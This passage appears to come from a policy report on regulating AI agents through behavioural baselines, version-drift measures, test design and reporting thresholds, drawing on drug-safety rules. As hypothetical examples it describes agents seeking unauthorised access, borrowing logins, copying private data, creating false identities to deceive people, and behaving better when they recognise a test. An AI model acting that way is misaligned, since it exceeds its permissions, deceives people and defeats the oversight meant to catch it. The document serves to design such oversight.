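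The regulator must also decide in advance how many cases trigger a review. If it chooses seven, an agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 3% chance of triggering one by chance. An agent with a rate of 4% would trigger one 96% of the time, but an agent with a rate of 2%, twice what the baseline allows, would do so only 39% of the time. Lowering the trigger to six would catch more of these agents but raise the false alarm rate to 8%.

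These figures assume independent runs. Running ten tasks 30 times each provides much less information than running 300 different tasks. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its test produced no false alarms in 20 components, which put an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same components by test condition gave 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The paper based its verdict on the 20 components and treated the 54-unit count as only descriptive.

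### Comparing behaviour before and after a change

Someone has to decide whether a baseline still applies if the developer has updated the agent since writing it. EU law raises a similar question about when a modified general-purpose model counts as new. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this threshold as only an indication of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the rule doesn't cover the original developer, whose later changes never create a new model.

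Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring behaviour instead. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their preferred method gives a model a score in each of four areas, which *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* lists as attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It then adds up the changes, ignoring their direction:

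distance = Σ |original score − new score|

If an update changes a model's scores from 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.2 to 4.0, 3.7, 3.6 and 4.1, the distance is the sum of the changes, 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest change, 0.6, partly because the distances from successive updates add up to the total distance as long as each score keeps moving in the same direction. Regulators should compare each version with the one they assessed, not the previous one. Otherwise, a developer could make ten changes of 0.1 without crossing a threshold of 0.5.

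Their other method compares individual answers, correcting for agreement that would occur by chance:

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two versions of an AI system can be equally accurate overall and still answer individual questions differently. Suppose each version answers 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and the two give the same answer to 90% of them. They would agree on about 81% by chance, mostly because both are usually right, so their agreement score, corrected for chance, is only 0.46 out of a possible 1.

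Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold for either method, because they consider that a policy decision. Their preferred method can also miss changes that matter for surprise, since a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change while its capabilities stay the same. An agent that starts borrowing colleagues' logins might get the same scores as before. The researchers suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave the details to future work.

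*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, offers a simple measure that would detect some of these changes. It runs the same requests through the old and new versions and calculates how often the type of outcome (such as answering, refusing or authorising an action) differs. Suppose that in 500 requests, an update makes the agent ask permission in ten cases where it used to act, and act in ten where it used to ask. The overall rate of unapproved actions stays the same, but the measure is 4%, and an investigator can look at those 20 cases. The measure would miss a change in the content of an answer.

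Some differences between versions of a model arise by chance. To measure how large these are, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each version every question twice. On a set of questions testing whether a model would decline resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A difference of that size between two versions therefore wouldn't show that anything had changed.

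Kaplan then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 pieces of medical advice, some of them subtly harmful. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often it declined the extra resources than the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
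| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A regulator testing the model with reasoning on would have detected no change until the harmful share was above 75%, even though the same model had changed a great deal with reasoning off. A baseline therefore has to record the model's settings, and testers should try the other settings that operators can choose. Kaplan used small models and caused the changes deliberately, so the study can't show how often ordinary updates cause such changes.

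Developers can't reliably predict such changes either. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that bounds in advance how much fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. This makes it hard for providers of learning systems to use the AI Act's exemption for planned changes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) likewise found no single signal that predicts which answers an update will make worse, so testers have to rerun their tests.

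Regulators may have to update their baseline for surprise often. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in eight runs that used GPT-4o as an evaluator in May 2026, and none in eight identical runs in June. The model's name, including its version date, hadn't changed, and the paper concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, but it suggests that yearly updates, as in drug trials, would be too slow for an AI baseline.

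A large departure still isn't a measure of agency or autonomy. In *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Pittman (2024) proposes measuring autonomy by counting the edits needed to turn a system's sequence of actions into the one a person would have followed, with more edits meaning more autonomy. He doesn't test the method experimentally. Under this method, a faulty delivery robot that made all the right turns in the wrong order would score higher than one that found its own way perfectly.

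### Baselines that nothing can contradict

A developer could write a baseline that no test result could contradict, for example that its agent "may occasionally take unexpected steps to complete a task". Regulators could ask the developer to name a result that would count as a departure from the baseline, and reject the baseline if the developer can't. The drug rules on specificity and severity would also help, because under them such a general statement wouldn't make any particular action expected.

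A precise baseline can be just as uninformative if its numbers are high enough. If the developer claimed only that the agent would seek unauthorised access in under 30% of runs, 12 cases in 300 wouldn't be a departure. But the developer would then have told its regulator and customers that the agent might do this in nearly a third of runs, and the regulator could impose stricter duties because of that forecast, without waiting for a surprise. Forecast scoring would also penalise the exaggeration. If the true rate is 4%, a forecast of 30% receives an average penalty of 0.56 bits, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 4%. Tying duties or damages to what a company expected gives it an incentive to misreport, which these measures reduce but don't remove.

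### Systems that behave differently under test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Kaplan found at least as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but couldn't rule out an effect from test recognition. Running more tests may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, this limits how much all the tests together can reveal. In that case, 3,000 clean runs might be hardly more informative than 300.

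Regulators could partly fix this by applying the same baseline to records of real use. Suppose the agent seeks unauthorised access in none of 300 test runs but in 12 of 300 randomly chosen customer sessions. If the true rate were the same in both, the chance of all 12 cases occurring in customer sessions would be about 1 in 4,600. The test was therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, perhaps because the agent recognised it or because customers' tasks were different. This comparison wouldn't expose an agent that also behaved well whenever it suspected somebody was reading its logs.

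### Rare but grave events

Some events are too rare for a test of ordinary size to measure. *SCARCE* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes around 10 million runs. Showing only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would still take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by estimating the probability in stages, a method that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces back to 1951. Suppose an agent looks for other people's credentials in 1 of 100 runs, uses a credential in 1 of 50 of those, and then copies private data in 1 of 20 of those. The combined probability is 1 in 100,000, but testers can estimate each stage separately by starting runs from the point the previous stage reached. The estimate will be too low if the agent can copy the data by a route that skips those stages.

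For the most serious events, regulators shouldn't wait for a rate. The US drug rule can require a report after a single case if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain severe skin reactions. An AI rule could similarly list actions that need a report the first time they happen, such as creating a false identity to deceive a stranger. An agent that did this once in 300 runs would still need a review despite the low rate.

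### Too many reports

The drug system also shows how review triggers can fail. The FDA's cancer drug office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014, according to *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). When FDA staff checked 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015, only 22 were informative. The paper warns that uninformative reports can make real signals harder to detect.

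In *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, Mezher (2016) writes that more than half of the 160 reports concerned reactions that the sponsors' own documents already listed. Only 38 met all three conditions for an urgent report, and 16 of those described events that were common among such patients anyway. The FDA officials blamed fear of liability, differences between countries' rules, and unclear thresholds. Sponsors evidently thought it safer to report too much than too little, even though a report isn't an admission.

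Excessive reporting can also burden the people who do it. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* notes that the extra work may prevent academic trials from finishing on time, or at all. Small AI developers could face a similar problem.

The FDA's main remedy is to analyse events together, because a single heart attack in a trial of elderly patients reveals little about the drug. Its *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) explains to sponsors how to do this. Ball's *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* says that EU regulators still prefer to receive every individual case because they worry that sponsors might miss a signal. The American approach isn't certain to work. The FDA had already required some combined analysis in 2010, and the number of urgent reports per drug application rose slightly afterwards.

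AI agents could produce far more reports than drug trials do. If an agent ran a million sessions a day and departed from its baseline in 0.5% of them, it would generate over 1.8 million reports a year, about 100 times as many as the FDA's cancer office received. A regulator could ask for immediate reports only of grave actions on a set list, and for monthly counts of all other departures. Software could compare those counts with the baseline, and the developer would have to explain any rate above the limit. The developer would also have to keep session records so that outside reviewers could check a random sample for cases the software had missed.
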